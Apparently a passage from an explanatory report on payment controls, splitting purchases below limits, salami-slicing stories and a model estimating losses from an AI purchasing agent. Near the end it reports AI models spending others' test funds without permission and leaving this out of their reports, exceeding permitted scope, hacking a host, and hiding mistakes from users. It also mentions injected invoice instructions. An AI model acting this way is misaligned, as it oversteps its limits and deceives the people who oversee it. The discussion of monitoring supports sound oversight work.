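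|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | 15% | 35% |
| Receipt by someone else | 34% | 30% |
| Either or both | 41% | 48% |

The overall rates have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the difference between 41% and 48% may be due to chance. The larger purchases also had to pass a stricter authorisation test, which included evidence of competing quotes. Still, the figures provide no evidence that officials documented large purchases more carefully than small ones.

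A missing signature does not prove theft, but GAO also searched for suspicious purchases and found some that show how a review can fail. A postmaster used his card to subscribe to two internet dating services for 15 months. These were the only charges on his statements, yet the Postal Service authorised and paid every one. An employee of the Department of Agriculture paid her live-in boyfriend more than $642,000 over six years before a whistleblower reported her.

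GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017), a later audit, was more reassuring. From a random sample of 300, auditors estimated that 22% of the more than 17 million micro-purchases made in fiscal 2014 had incomplete paperwork. An estimated 6% lacked an adequate receipt, 12% lacked a documented request or prior approval, and 11% lacked the approving official's later approval, with some purchases failing more than one test. The decline from 41% to 22% does not measure improvement, because the two audits tested different things.

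The auditors received at least some documents for all but two of the 300 purchases and judged none of those potentially fraudulent. A separate search among high-risk purchases found no improper ones. If 1% of all micro-purchases had been fraudulent, a simple random sample of 300 would have contained none only about 5% of the time. The true rate was probably below about 1%, if the auditors could recognise fraud from the paperwork. Even a rate that low could mean a lot of fraud, since agencies spent $8.7 billion on micro-purchases that year.

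### A department that refused prior approval

The same audit led to a dispute about the break-even rule. The Department of the Interior let its cardholders make most micro-purchases without a documented request or prior approval. It spent about $395 million this way in fiscal 2014. GAO recommended that the department require this documentation. According to GAO, the department replied that this would cost more than it would save taxpayers.

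The average federal micro-purchase that year was about $470. If documenting each request cost a hypothetical $5, the requirement would have to prevent improper spending worth more than about 1% of the value of purchases to pay for itself. Judging by the audit's random sample, fraud was probably rarer than that, although improper spending also includes waste and honest error. The department's refusal looks reasonable on these numbers.

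But GAO answered that the department could define "broad, but not unlimited" authorisations in advance. Another agency had given a cardholder a yearly authorisation for engineering supplies, road crew supplies and simple services. One such authorisation covers many purchases, so it adds very little work to each. The approving official can also check the statement against it, which makes the later review more useful.

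### The higher threshold

The micro-purchase threshold has risen from $2,500 at the time of GAO's first audit to $15,000 about twenty years later, much faster than consumer prices. The government described the latest increase as an inflation adjustment that would preserve the status quo. Federal agencies made an average of about 49,000 awards a year between $10,000 and $15,000 from 2022 to 2024, according to the Federal Register. The new threshold therefore allows agencies to spend roughly $500 million to $740 million a year with less competition than before. The amount may be higher, because GSA does not report card purchases to the database behind these figures.

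The argument for a high threshold is that ordinary procurement is expensive. PaymentsJournal's *Paperwork Over Plastic* cites an estimate that paying by card saves the government about $70 in administrative costs per purchase. If 2% of purchases were improper, that saving would equal the expected loss on a purchase of $3,500. On a $15,000 purchase, $70 is less than 0.5% of the price, and an employee who asks only one supplier could easily overpay by that much. But the $70 is an average, and the saving on a large purchase is probably greater.

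### The $1 limit

In February 2025, GSA cut the limit on all its employees' cards to $1 and asked 15 other agencies to reduce their limits and the number of cards, according to GSA (2025). GSA has no legal power to set other agencies' limits, according to Federal News Network's *VA gets GSA request to slash total number of employees* (2025). An executive order of 26 February froze most agency employees' cards for 30 days, with exceptions for disaster relief and some other work. In March, the Defense Department reduced the limit on its civilian employees' purchase cards to $1, according to Defense One's *Pentagon freezes government credit cards in DOGE cost-savings push* (2025).

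By late March, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which led the campaign, had counted 298,903 cards that agencies had deactivated or limited to $1. The Washington Times (2025) reports that only 35,493 of these were purchase cards, and the rest were travel cards.

A $1 limit on a card prevents almost all misuse, but it also blocks almost all legitimate purchases. *DOGE's $1 spending card limit touches everything* (Natanson, Davies and Lamothe, 2025) describes disruption to rubbish collection at national parks and to supplies of liquid nitrogen for military medical research. One federal worker quoted by Fortune (2025) was asking other offices to share supplies. Agencies could approve exceptions, but someone then had to review purchases that previously needed no advance approval.

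The freeze expired on 28 March, according to GSA's *Guidance on the Charge Card Freeze* (2025), though agencies still had to keep the number of cards to a minimum. According to GSA's *Statistics and Reports*, spending on all types of federal cards was $39.4 billion for the whole fiscal year, down from $39.7 billion the year before. The average transaction rose from $441 to $480, which implies about 9% fewer transactions. Employees may have made fewer small purchases or combined them into larger ones. These totals do not show how much misuse the restrictions prevented.

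The reorganisation also interrupted some oversight. The Social Security Administration did not submit its required reports on purchase card violations during fiscal 2025, according to SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration Charge Card Program Risk Low* (2026). The agency's card coordinator explained that it had reorganised its card program because of the executive order.

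### Exceptions that stay open

A limit can also weaken gradually. At the National Archives, the bank rejects card purchases from types of business not on a standard list. If a cardholder needs to buy from another type, the finance office can add it to the card. The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025) examined 24 purchases from fiscal 2024 that depended on such additions and found that 19 lacked enough information to justify them. The Archives had no process for removing additions, so a cardholder could keep buying from an added type of business indefinitely.

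The auditors also found two monthly statements that the bank's system had closed automatically because the approving official had not approved them in time. The sampled purchases on those statements, which cost $7,077 and $4,685, in effect passed without the review that the rules required.

The auditors deliberately chose 49 high-risk purchases out of 11,153, so these failure rates don't represent the whole program. But the cases are a useful warning for the example company, which may think it automatically approves only payments below $250 when some larger ones also pass because a manager didn't respond by a deadline.

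### Payment cards for AI agents

Financial technology companies have begun to issue cards that AI agents can use to buy supplies, book travel and pay suppliers without an employee entering the card details, according to PYMNTS, a payments trade publication. One issuer, Ramp, explains how the cards work in its guide *Virtual cards for AI agents*. Because Ramp sells these cards, the guide is evidence of what issuers offer, but not of how well the controls work.

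According to Ramp, the agent's software asks the issuer for a card and specifies a spending limit, permitted types of merchant and an expiry date. The issuer checks the request against the company's own rules and returns the card details. When the agent tries to pay, the issuer checks the amount against the per-payment and total limits, whether the merchant and region are permitted, and how many payments were made recently. It declines the payment if any check fails. A card for one purchase of office supplies might expire after an hour, and one for a software subscription after a year. The company can also cancel a card immediately.

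A card that permits one payment of $2,500 to an office supplier can still be used to buy supplies that nobody needs, or that never arrive. Ramp's claim that a card restricted to a single transaction "eliminates any risk of error or overspending" is therefore too strong.

A controller who gives an agent such cards should also check who sets the limits. If the agent proposes each card's limits, only the company rules that the issuer applies to the request constrain them. If the agent can get a new card for every purchase, the company also needs a limit on total spending across all the cards.

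Chief financial officers seem cautious about how much they would let an agent do. PYMNTS reports that 52% of those it surveyed would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to cash management or payment timing, but fewer than one in three would let it move money between budgets. Neither figure measures how many would let an agent buy things within a fixed limit, which is riskier than letting it give advice but less risky than letting it control budgets.

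### A hard cap and a written policy

The example company could limit the agent's small payments to $120,000 a month by writing the limit into the agent's instructions, or by having the card issuer decline any payment that would take the month's total above it.

The written policy works only if the agent follows it. The agent might lose track of the total, misread the rule or obey a false instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice. It might also ignore the policy to pursue another goal. The company would learn of the breach only when someone added up the payments. Employees break written rules too. Cardholders at the National Archives must not share their cards, but one employee had saved a colleague's card details in a personal online shopping account.

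The issuer's cap doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Even if the agent misdirected every card payment, the company could lose no more than $120,000 a month, provided the agent can't raise the cap or obtain cards outside it. The cap doesn't cover bank transfers, which the company would have to limit separately.

A federal card for commuting costs has a monthly limit equal to the employee's travel benefit and works only at certain types of merchant. In its 2017 audit, GAO marked 11 purchases on these cards as incomplete because no official had formally approved them afterwards, though the bank had enforced the limit on every one. But the permitted merchant codes also included freight railways and a car rental company, so officials still had to check that employees were spending the money on commuting.

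A written policy can set requirements that a card issuer cannot verify, such as buying only what a department has requested. The company therefore has reason to use both a policy and a card cap, and to set the cap close to what it expects the agent to spend. The small payments average $100,000 a month, so the $120,000 cap leaves some room for busy months. A $500,000 cap would rarely inconvenience anyone, but it would let the agent spend $4.8 million a year more than the average before the issuer declined a payment.

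A company can require a person to approve larger payments and have the payment system enforce this. PYMNTS describes approvals that apply only to an exact amount, recipient and account, so that the agent cannot change the payment afterwards. It also recommends that no single person or program be able to request, approve and make the same payment. The approver still has to check what she is approving, and whoever authorised the postmaster's dating subscriptions evidently did not do so.

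## Splitting payments below a limit, and the salami-slicing stories

A limit on each payment works only if buyers do not divide their purchases to stay under it. At the example company, a department manager may approve purchases of up to $25,000. If she needs $40,000 of furniture and orders it in two lots of $20,000, nobody more senior has to approve either order. *Splitting* means dividing one purchase into smaller ones, as she did, so that each falls below a limit the whole would exceed.

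Many small orders are honest. A department that buys $200 of paper every week is not splitting a $10,400 purchase, because it needs the paper week by week. GIACC's *Module 3*, a training text on corruption in construction projects, accepts that separate contracts can make commercial sense, as when a builder and an electrician may each do their own part of a job more cheaply than one firm would do both. Splitting is improper when its purpose is to avoid the rules for larger purchases. A US federal rule, quoted in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2021), forbids officials to break up a purchase "merely to permit use of simplified acquisition procedures."

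A buyer can also get under a limit by lowering the value of a single contract. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) gives the example of a Colombian agency that faces a limit of $7,112 and expects to pay $7,250. The agency could illegally split the purchase into two contracts of $4,000, or legally estimate a single contract at $6,900. The lower estimate may save money if the agency then makes do with less.

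*Salami slicing* means taking money from many accounts or customers in amounts too small for each victim to bother about. Unlike someone who splits payments, the thief may have no approval limit to avoid.

### Contracts just below a threshold

Most evidence on splitting comes from governments, because they publish the values of their contracts. Researchers group the contracts into narrow value bands and use the bands far from a threshold to estimate how many contracts should lie just below it. If there are many more than expected, a pattern economists call *bunching*, buyers have probably adjusted some of the values.

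In July 2006, the Czech Republic allowed public bodies to choose which firms to invite for contracts below new thresholds, as long as they invited at least five. Above the thresholds, any firm could still compete. Palguta and Pertold (2015), in *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, describe data on more than 45,000 purchases from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion. They compared contract values before and after the reform so that they would not mistake an existing cluster just below a threshold for a response to the new rule.

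The published version, *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017), reports clusters of contracts just below the thresholds in construction and services, and weaker clusters in goods. Among the manipulated contracts, the researchers found a threefold increase in the probability that the winner was a firm with anonymous owners. Czech companies could at the time issue shares that belonged to whoever held the certificate, so an official could secretly own a supplier. An anonymous owner may be honest, but a wish to save paperwork would not explain why these firms won more often.

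Carril studied US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. At the start of fiscal year 2011, the government raised the limit for simplified buying procedures from $100,000 to $150,000, and the cluster of contracts just below the old limit moved to just below the new one. Splitting seems to explain little of the clustering, because it looked almost the same when Carril kept only cases in which an office bought from a supplier, or bought a type of product, once in the year.

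Carril estimates that raising the limit led to more than 4,000 additional contracts a year, worth $546 million. Some purchases had apparently not been worth the paperwork under the lower limit. The number of contracts rose even though splitting should also have become rarer, since an office no longer needed to divide a $120,000 purchase into two contracts.

The newest study, *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026), has the best method for separating the effects of thresholds from those of round numbers. It covers about 512,000 competitive purchases in Colombia from 2015 to 2026. Each public body there has two thresholds, which depend on its budget and change every January with the minimum wage. Purchases up to the small-purchase threshold need only a quick procedure, and those above the tender threshold generally need a full public tender. The researchers found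 no clusters of purchases at the previous year's thresholds.

| | Small-purchase threshold | Tender threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Excess purchases just below it | 49,631 | 3,157 |
| Share of all purchases in the last 5% below it | 86% | 63% |
| Purchases missing above it, as a share of the excess | 31% | 80% |
| Average bidders: manipulated purchases / purchases just above | 3.1 / 3.3 | 3.5 / 7.0 |
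| Won by a regular supplier: manipulated / just above | 29% / 19% | 18% / 17% |

The third row, from a slightly different estimate, helps show what buyers did. If they had only lowered the values of contracts slightly above the threshold, the number missing above it would equal the excess below. At the small-purchase threshold, the number missing is much smaller than the excess, so most of the excess must have come from elsewhere. Buyers may have split larger purchases or used the quick procedure for things they previously bought another way.

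Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño therefore looked for splitting directly. For each small purchase, they checked whether the same public body had made another purchase of the same kind of product within 45 days. Purchases just below the threshold were no more likely than other small purchases to have a match. They were 0.6 percentage points more likely to have a match from the same supplier, for which the usual rate was 2%. The researchers concluded that splitting occurs but explains little of the excess.

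Ivars and Olave Cruz studied only national agencies in Colombia and found that buyers mainly lowered contract values at the small-purchase threshold, while splitting seemed more important at the tender threshold. The table and the newer study's separate figures for national agencies suggest the opposite. The size of a cluster is therefore a poor measure of the amount of splitting, even when researchers use the same country's records.

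### Clusters without corruption

Some clusters have nothing to do with a rule. People like round numbers, and Carril found small spikes at multiples of $5,000 and $10,000. A threshold can also become a customary budget figure. In Colombia, the number of purchases rose slightly just below the thresholds even under procedures that the thresholds did not cover. The researchers estimate that this habit accounts for about a tenth of the main clusters.

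Even where the rule causes the cluster, the buyer may have had a good reason. Palguta and Pertold list three possible motives: saving the organisation time and money, saving the official effort, and steering the contract to a friendly supplier. The cluster looks the same in all three cases. Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost twice as much manipulation at the small-purchase threshold in the last quarter of the year as in the second or third, which suggests that many buyers were rushing to spend their budgets.

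It is also unclear how much harm the manipulation does. In Colombia, manipulated purchases below the tender threshold attracted half as many bidders as purchases just above it, and their winning prices were 4.6% below the estimate, compared with 8.7% for the purchases above it. But the manipulated purchases had only 0.2 fewer bidders than ordinary purchases of the same value, so most of the lost competition seems to come from the simpler procedure, which honest buyers below the threshold also use.

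In the United States, contracts above the threshold had more cost overruns and delays, although they faced stricter rules. Carril argues that the rules prevented some waste but also stopped capable officials from using their judgment. A VoxEU summary of research into Italian public buyers suggests that getting around strict rules may both improve quality and increase abuse.

A cluster is more suspicious when other evidence also suggests wrongdoing. *Recurrent losers* (2026) looked in the Philippines for firms that repeatedly bid against the same winners and lost, which can be a sign that they bid only to make the competition look real. In markets where such patterns were most interconnected, 20% of contracts had budgets within 5% below an approval limit, compared with 10% in other markets. This does not prove collusion in any particular contract, but it gives an investigator a better starting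 point than the cluster alone.

### Looking for split payments

A reviewer at the example company can begin by adding up what each supplier received over a period. Such totals can reveal many split contracts, as the Spanish news organisation Civio has shown. Spanish rules prevent public bodies from directly awarding one company several small contracts that together exceed €15,000 or €40,000, depending on the type of contract. Civio's *Thousands of public contracts fail to comply with the law* (2020) found more than 6,500 awards that broke this rule in the first seven months of 2019. In an earlier case, the Zaragoza Air Base had €49,000 to renovate its kitchens, enough to require a public tender, but it divided the work into smaller contracts and awarded them directly.

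Totals also produce many false alarms if the reviewer sets the test too broadly. Suppose the AI agent's 6,000 small payments, each below the $250 limit for automatic approval, go to 150 suppliers. The average supplier receives about three payments a month, worth $667 in total. A list of suppliers that received more than $250 in a month would include nearly all of them. The list becomes more useful if the reviewer adds up only payments for the same kind of item, for the same department, within a few weeks.

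She can also check whether unusually many payments fall just below a limit. If the limit is $250, a popular subscription that costs $249 would trigger this test for an innocent reason. She can often rule out such explanations by looking at what happened when the limit changed. If the company raised the limit to $300 and the cluster moved to $299, the limit was probably the cause, since a subscription would still have cost $249.

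*Digit tests* rely on a regularity called Benford's law. In many large collections of amounts, low first digits are more common than high ones, and the expected share of amounts that begin with the digits *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). For amounts beginning with 24, such as $24.10 or $24,100, this is 1.77%. A much higher share might mean that managers are splitting purchases to stay below the $25,000 limit.

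The test is weak when the reviewer applies it to all 400,000 of the company's payments. She would expect about 7,090 of them to begin with 24, and chance alone could easily change that number by 80 or more. Forty split payments of $24,500, worth almost $1 million, would not stand out. Suppose she tests only the payments between $10,000 and $100,000, and there are 12,000 of them. She would expect 213 to begin with 24, and 40 more would be nearly three times the usual chance variation.

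An auditor who tests all 90 possible pairs of first digits should expect about four to differ from Benford's law by more than twice the usual variation, even if nobody has done anything wrong. Fixed prices and standard fees also cause legitimate payments to depart from Benford's law.

### Why a total works better than a lower limit

Lowering the limit on each payment doesn't prevent splitting, and it adds to the cost of review. Suppose the example company discovers splitting and cuts the agent's limit from $250 to $100. Someone can still pass $1,000 without review by splitting it into ten payments instead of four, and the company loses the same amount. If 5,000 of the agent's 6,000 small payments are above $100, the company also has to review those, which costs $25,000 a year at $5 each.

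A cumulative limit applies to the total amount paid, however many payments the agent makes. For example, the agent might be allowed to pay a supplier no more than $1,000 a month without review. The limit should cover related suppliers together, such as those that share a bank account. A company can set it higher for a supplier that many departments use.

The period a limit covers also matters. A limit that resets on the first of each month would allow $1,000 on 31 May and another $1,000 on 1 June. A limit on the total for the last 30 days, recalculated each day, would prevent this. Buyers do time their contracts around dates. Colombia bans most direct contracting, in which a public body chooses its supplier without competition, for about four months around presidential elections. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that the number of these contracts in the two weeks before the ban was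 about three times its level in years without an election.

### The story of the stolen half-cents

In the best-known story about salami slicing, a programmer changes the software that calculates interest at a bank. If a customer has earned $3.4275, the bank pays her $3.42, and the programmer sends the remaining three-quarters of a cent to his own account. Nobody complains, because every customer receives the amount on her statement.

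The leftover fractions would average about half a cent, so the programmer would collect:

$0.005 × 10,000,000 transactions = $50,000

Even that modest sum needs a lot of transactions. A bank that paid monthly interest on 100,000 accounts would take more than eight years to make 10 million payments. Half a cent on each of the example company's 400,000 payments would come to $2,000 a year, and the agent's share of those payments would yield $100. Suppliers also send invoices in whole cents, so there would normally be no fractions to collect.

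The story became popular partly through Donn Parker, a researcher at SRI International who began collecting reports of computer crime in the early 1970s. A manual that SRI prepared for the US Justice Department in 1979 described salami techniques and illustrated the rounding version with a worked example using savings accounts. In another popular version, a programmer at a mail-order company sends the fractions to an invented person named Zwana. The marketing department accidentally exposes him when it picks the last name on the alphabetical list for a publicity event.

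Films then made the idea famous. In *Superman III* (1983), a programmer collects the half-cents from his colleagues' pay and gives himself away by driving to work in a Ferrari. The characters in *Office Space* (1999) copy the scheme from that film, but because of a misplaced decimal point they take more than $300,000 in a few days.

People usually tell the rounding story without naming a bank or a court, and there seems to be no documented case of anyone stealing a large sum this way. The story is poor evidence that such thefts are common or profitable, although somebody may have tried it and a bank might have kept quiet.

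### Real thefts in small pieces

People have stolen money in larger slices than half a cent. Online brokerages often check that a customer's linked bank account is genuine by sending it a tiny deposit. In 2008, US prosecutors charged Michael Largent, a Californian, with using a program to open about 58,000 brokerage accounts and collect these deposits. He obtained roughly $50,000 in six months, or about 86 cents per account, and later pleaded guilty.

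According to *Wired*'s report on the indictment, identity checks at the brokerage Charles Schwab revealed thousands of accounts with false details, and investigators traced more than 11,000 of them to five internet addresses. Largent had also collected about $8,000 in similar deposits from Google's payment service. His bank had asked him about those because thousands of small transfers were arriving in his account.

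In 2010, the US Federal Trade Commission sued a group over a much larger and longer scheme. The group had made about 1.35 million false card charges over roughly four years, mostly for less than $10 each, totaling about $9.5 million. Cardholders noticed only about 79,000 of the charges, or 6%. But the group needed merchant accounts to charge the cards and bank accounts to receive the money, and the Commission could trace the payments through them.

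Sometimes people notice an irregularity but misunderstand its cause. In the 1990s, a Taco Bell employee in Maryland reprogrammed a cash register to record $2.99 items as one cent and kept the difference. He took about $3,600, which would have required about 1,200 sales. His managers reportedly blamed a technical fault until he boasted to colleagues.

A payment split into small pieces can pass every check on single payments, but the pieces still add up in the recipient's total, which is usually the best place to look for them. If the example company's agent sent $50,000 to one new supplier in 250 payments of $200, no payment would exceed the limit. The supplier would still have received more than six times the $8,000 or so that the average small supplier gets in a year. It would appear near the top of a list of suppliers sorted by yearly total, but someone would still have to read the list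 and ask what the company got for the money.

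## How much a delegated system could misdirect before someone noticed

The audit thresholds invite a tempting argument about the example company's AI agent:

1. The external auditor looks for misstatements above $8 million.
2. Smaller ones go unnoticed.
3. The agent could therefore take almost $8 million.

The statement about the auditor is roughly right, although some smaller misstatements matter because of their nature. But other people may still notice smaller sums, because materiality is based on what matters to investors, and the company's managers, clerks and suppliers watch much smaller amounts. The conclusion can also understate the possible loss, because the auditor's threshold applies only to errors in the accounts, and the agent can waste money that the accounts record correctly.

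### Who would react, and to what

A *notice threshold* is the amount or pattern at which a particular person, control or outside party would actually react. The amounts in the table are invented, except for the auditor's.

| Who or what reacts | Trigger | Notice threshold | No reaction if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the bank statement | A payment missing from the books | One cent | The books show the payment |
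| Matching of orders, deliveries and invoices | A difference in price or quantity | 2% of the invoice | All three records agree |
| A real supplier | An unpaid invoice | One invoice, a few weeks late | No real supplier is owed money |
| Department manager | Spending above budget | 5% of the budget | The budget has room |
| Controller | The agent's total spending above budget | $500,000 a month | The budget has room |
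| External auditor | An error in the accounts | $400,000 to list it, normally $8 million to call it material | The accounts are correct |

Some of these thresholds are close to zero, regardless of materiality. If the agent paid out $2,500, which is 0.03% of materiality, without recording it, the books would differ from the bank statement and a clerk would ask why. If it sent $2,500 owed to a real supplier to another account, the supplier would ask for its money.

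A low threshold helps only if the check can detect that kind of diversion. If the agent pays for office supplies that never arrive and itself records them as delivered, the records will match and no real supplier will be waiting for payment. The department manager may be the only person in the table who reacts, and only if her budget is tight or she wanted the supplies.

Managers' thresholds also add up. If the agent buys for 50 departments with budgets of $1 million each, and each manager ignores an overspend of up to 5%, the company could lose $2.5 million a year before any of them asked a question. The controller sees the total, but the loss would average about $208,000 a month, well below the $500,000 at which she investigates. She would have a better chance of noticing the loss if she also saw supplier totals across all departments.

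Losses can also exceed $8 million. If the agent pays 20% too much for everything it buys, the company loses about $8.3 million a year, yet the accounts correctly report purchases of $50 million. Materiality also relates to one year's accounts, and a loss can continue for several years. The total loss is limited by how much the agent can spend and how long it takes someone to stop it.

### A simple model

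Suppose that a diversion takes *r* dollars a month and that, in every month it continues, there is a chance *h* that someone discovers and stops it. Then:

expected total = r / h

If an agent diverts an amount *r* each month and has a constant monthly chance *h* of being discovered and stopped, the chance that it is still able to take the money in month *n* is (1 − *h*)ⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying this by *r* and summing over all months gives an expected total loss of *r* / *h*. For example, a diversion of $10,000 a month with a 5% monthly chance of discovery would last 20 months and cost $200,000 on average.

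Half of such diversions would end within 14 months and cost $140,000 or less, but about one in twenty would last longer than 58 months and cost more than $580,000.

The model treats *r* and *h* as separate, but a larger diversion is often easier to find. Suppose an internal auditor selects 32 dollars at random each month from the agent's purchases and recognises every bad payment. If the agent diverts $13,000 a month, she has roughly a 10% chance each month of selecting a diverted dollar. If it diverts $26,000, her chance is almost twice as high. The expected total loss is about $140,000 in both cases, because she tends to find the larger diversion sooner. Accidental discovery may not depend on the amount, in which case doubling the rate doubles the expected loss.

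### A check against human frauds

In the employee frauds collected by the ACFE, the median loss was $104,000 and the median duration was 12 months. These figures give a rough idea of how much a delegated system could misdirect, and for how long, before someone noticed. Dividing the median loss by the median duration gives about $8,700 a month, while the ACFE reports an overall rate of $9,400 a month.

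Dividing the median loss by the median duration gives only a rough indication of how much a typical fraud takes each month. For example, if three frauds took $10,000 in one month, $24,000 in 12 months and $600,000 in 60 months, the calculation would give $2,000 a month, although two of the three took $10,000 a month.

The durations are more useful for estimating *h*. They roughly fit a steady 6% chance of discovery each month:

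| Discovered within | ACFE cases | Model with h = 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 31% |
| 12 months | 56% | 52% |
| 24 months | 78% | 77% |
| 36 months | 87% | 89% |
| 60 months | 95% | 98% |

More frauds last beyond five years than the model predicts, probably because some are harder to find than others. The 6% is also too high for frauds as a whole, because the cases include only frauds that someone eventually discovered.

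If a fraud takes $8,700 a month and has a 6% chance of being discovered each month, the expected total loss is $145,000. That is reasonably close to the median loss but only a tenth of the mean, $1,457,000. A single rate cannot reproduce the mean because some thieves take money much faster than others. According to the ACFE, the typical fraud by one person took $4,600 a month, and the typical fraud by three or more people took $27,000. The model is therefore good enough for estimating orders of magnitude, but not for setting a budget.

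### The estimate for the example company

One percent of the agent's spending is $500,000 a year, or about $42,000 a month. A year's loss at that rate is 6% of materiality and 0.025% of the company's revenue, so an investor would have little reason to care. The table shows the expected total for this rate, one-tenth of it, and ten times it.

| Share of the agent's spending | Per month | h = 20% (5 months) | h = 6% (17 months) | h = 2% (50 months) |
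|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4,200 | $21,000 | $69,000 | $210,000 |
| 1% | $42,000 | $210,000 | $690,000 | $2.1 million |
| 10% | $417,000 | $2.1 million | $6.9 million | $21 million |

A low estimate is about $20,000, for a company that loses little and checks well. The middle estimate is about $700,000, which assumes that the agent diverts 1% and that the company takes as long to discover it as companies take to discover human fraud.

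A high estimate is about $7 million. To misdirect that much, the agent would have to divert a tenth of its spending for well over a year. Most department managers would notice this if their budgets were based on honest spending, but if the agent had diverted money since its first day, the company might have based the budgets on the inflated figures. The estimate doesn't depend on materiality, so its closeness to the $8 million in the tempting argument is a coincidence.

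The $21 million in the last cell is hard to believe, because the company would have to lose $5 million a year, 3% of its pre-tax profit, for more than four years without anyone asking what it got for the money.

A tenfold change in either number changes the total tenfold, but *h* is much more uncertain. The company can cap *r* with a limit on total spending. For example, even if all the small payments that pass without review were bad, they would cost at most $1.2 million a year. The company cannot set *h* in the same way and may not know its value.

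The monthly chance of discovery depends most on whether anyone other than the agent confirms that the goods arrived. If the agent makes 17 bad payments of $2,500 each month, and the employees who expected the goods report only 5% of the missing deliveries, there is still a 58% chance of at least one report a month. If one report is enough to expose the rest, the expected total falls from $690,000 to about $72,000.

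If the agent orders things that nobody requested, no employee is waiting for them, so *h* could be 1% or less. At 1%, the same diversion would cost $4.2 million over about eight years, assuming the company kept the agent that long. An agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments, the combination PYMNTS warns about, would be the most likely to have such a low chance of discovery.

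### How software differs from a dishonest employee

There seem to be no published field data on AI agents deliberately diverting their employers' money. The 6% figure is based on human thieves, and AI agents differ from them in ways that could make it higher or lower.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds the ACFE studied, but they would probably be rarer with an agent, which shows few of a human thief's warning signs. If nobody reported the agent and no other check replaced tips, *h* would fall from 6% to about 3.4%, and the middle estimate would rise from $690,000 to $1.2 million. The real effect is probably smaller, because employees and suppliers can still complain about what the agent does.

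Speed could matter more, because the agent spends an average of $200,000 per working day, almost twice the median loss from an entire human fraud. An error or diversion that affected all of its payments could cost more in a day than a typical thief takes in a year, before any monthly check. The r / h formula assumes a steady loss, so it is of little use for estimating a sudden one. A daily spending limit would protect the company better than a more careful monthly review.

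The company's main advantage is that it can log everything the agent does. According to the ACFE, frauds that automated monitoring caught had typically lasted seven months, compared with 18 months for those that external auditors caught. The two methods may find different kinds of fraud, so this does not prove that monitoring would cut the time by more than half. Monitoring works only if someone reads the results or the software raises an alarm.

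The nearest real case involves an OpenAI research model. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 the model was assigned to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The task required tokens to pay fees on Sepolia, a test network, but OpenAI had not provided any. The model wrote a program that derived accounts from publicly known recovery phrases, checked 362 addresses and used one that held enough tokens. Its reasoning log shows that it considered whether it had permission and decided that the use was acceptable, partly because the tokens had no real-world value. It then reported that the task was complete without saying whose funds it had used.

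OpenAI discovered this on 25 September, 91 days later, while reviewing older models' activity, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task*. The evidence had apparently been in the model's log the whole time.

The account paid only network fees, in worthless tokens, and the model was trying to finish its assigned task rather than enrich anyone, so this was not a diversion of an employer's money. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not intend its disclosures of such cases to indicate how often models misbehave, so the case cannot supply a value for *h*. But it shows that a model can spend funds without permission, omit this from its report and go undiscovered for three months at a company that employs experts on the subject.

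Closer monitoring can reveal problems much sooner. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, began a cyber security evaluation on 25 July 2026. By 3 August, it had told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope. It identified 19 cases, two of them involving an OpenAI model. At $42,000 a month, a diversion would cost about $12,000 over those nine days, compared with about $125,000 over the 91 days of the Sepolia case.

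Even alarming evidence may not lead to quick action. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the attack had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI later admitted that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In the model, discovery means recognising the problem and stopping it, so a warning that nobody acts on does not count.

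The Paypers describes another case, in which a model put instructions into its task summaries to hide mistakes from users. This gives a controller one more reason to rely on records the agent did not write.

### Diversions among honest mistakes

An AI agent will also make honest mistakes, which make a diversion harder to find. Tests of AI models in accounting suggest that there could be many such mistakes.

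In a test by the accounting software company DualEntry, the best of 19 models reached 77.3% accuracy on 101 accounting workflows, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. DualEntry has an interest in showing that general-purpose models need additional controls. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) used harder tasks, such as reconciling accounts at month-end. Accountants wrote 160 tasks for ten invented companies and listed what a correct answer to each should contain. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of these criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right in all eight attempts, and for 93 tasks, no model gave a fully correct answer in any attempt.

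Some of the mistakes resemble control failures. Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted, because it treated a program director's report as the donor's written permission. Another model checked a law firm's accounts and found $2,950 of mislabelled costs but missed $23,500 of lawyers' fees in the wrong account. It had not opened the document that explained how to treat those fees.

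These scores can't be used as an error rate for the example company's payments, because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks on which three earlier models had scored badly, and an office-supply order is simpler than a month-end reconciliation. If the agent got 23% of its payments wrong, it would make 4,600 bad payments a year, and the company would presumably stop using it.

The size of the errors matters as well as their number. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticises tests that only count answers as right or wrong, since deleting a company's database is far worse than misspelling a command. An agent with a 2% error rate might make 400 mistakes a year of $5 each, costing the company $2,000, or pay $2,500 to the wrong supplier 400 times, costing it $1 million.

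Business simulations measure money but do not separate the causes of a loss. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has an AI agent run online shops and scores it by the balance it accumulates. According to *AutoVend* (2026), other tests in which an agent runs a business also rely mainly on the economic result. An agent that secretly gave money away would end with a lower balance, just like one that had bargained badly or bought too much stock. Vending-Bench, an early simulation in which an agent ran a single vending machine over about 2,000 messages, found failures of long-term coherence, so honest agents can also lose money.

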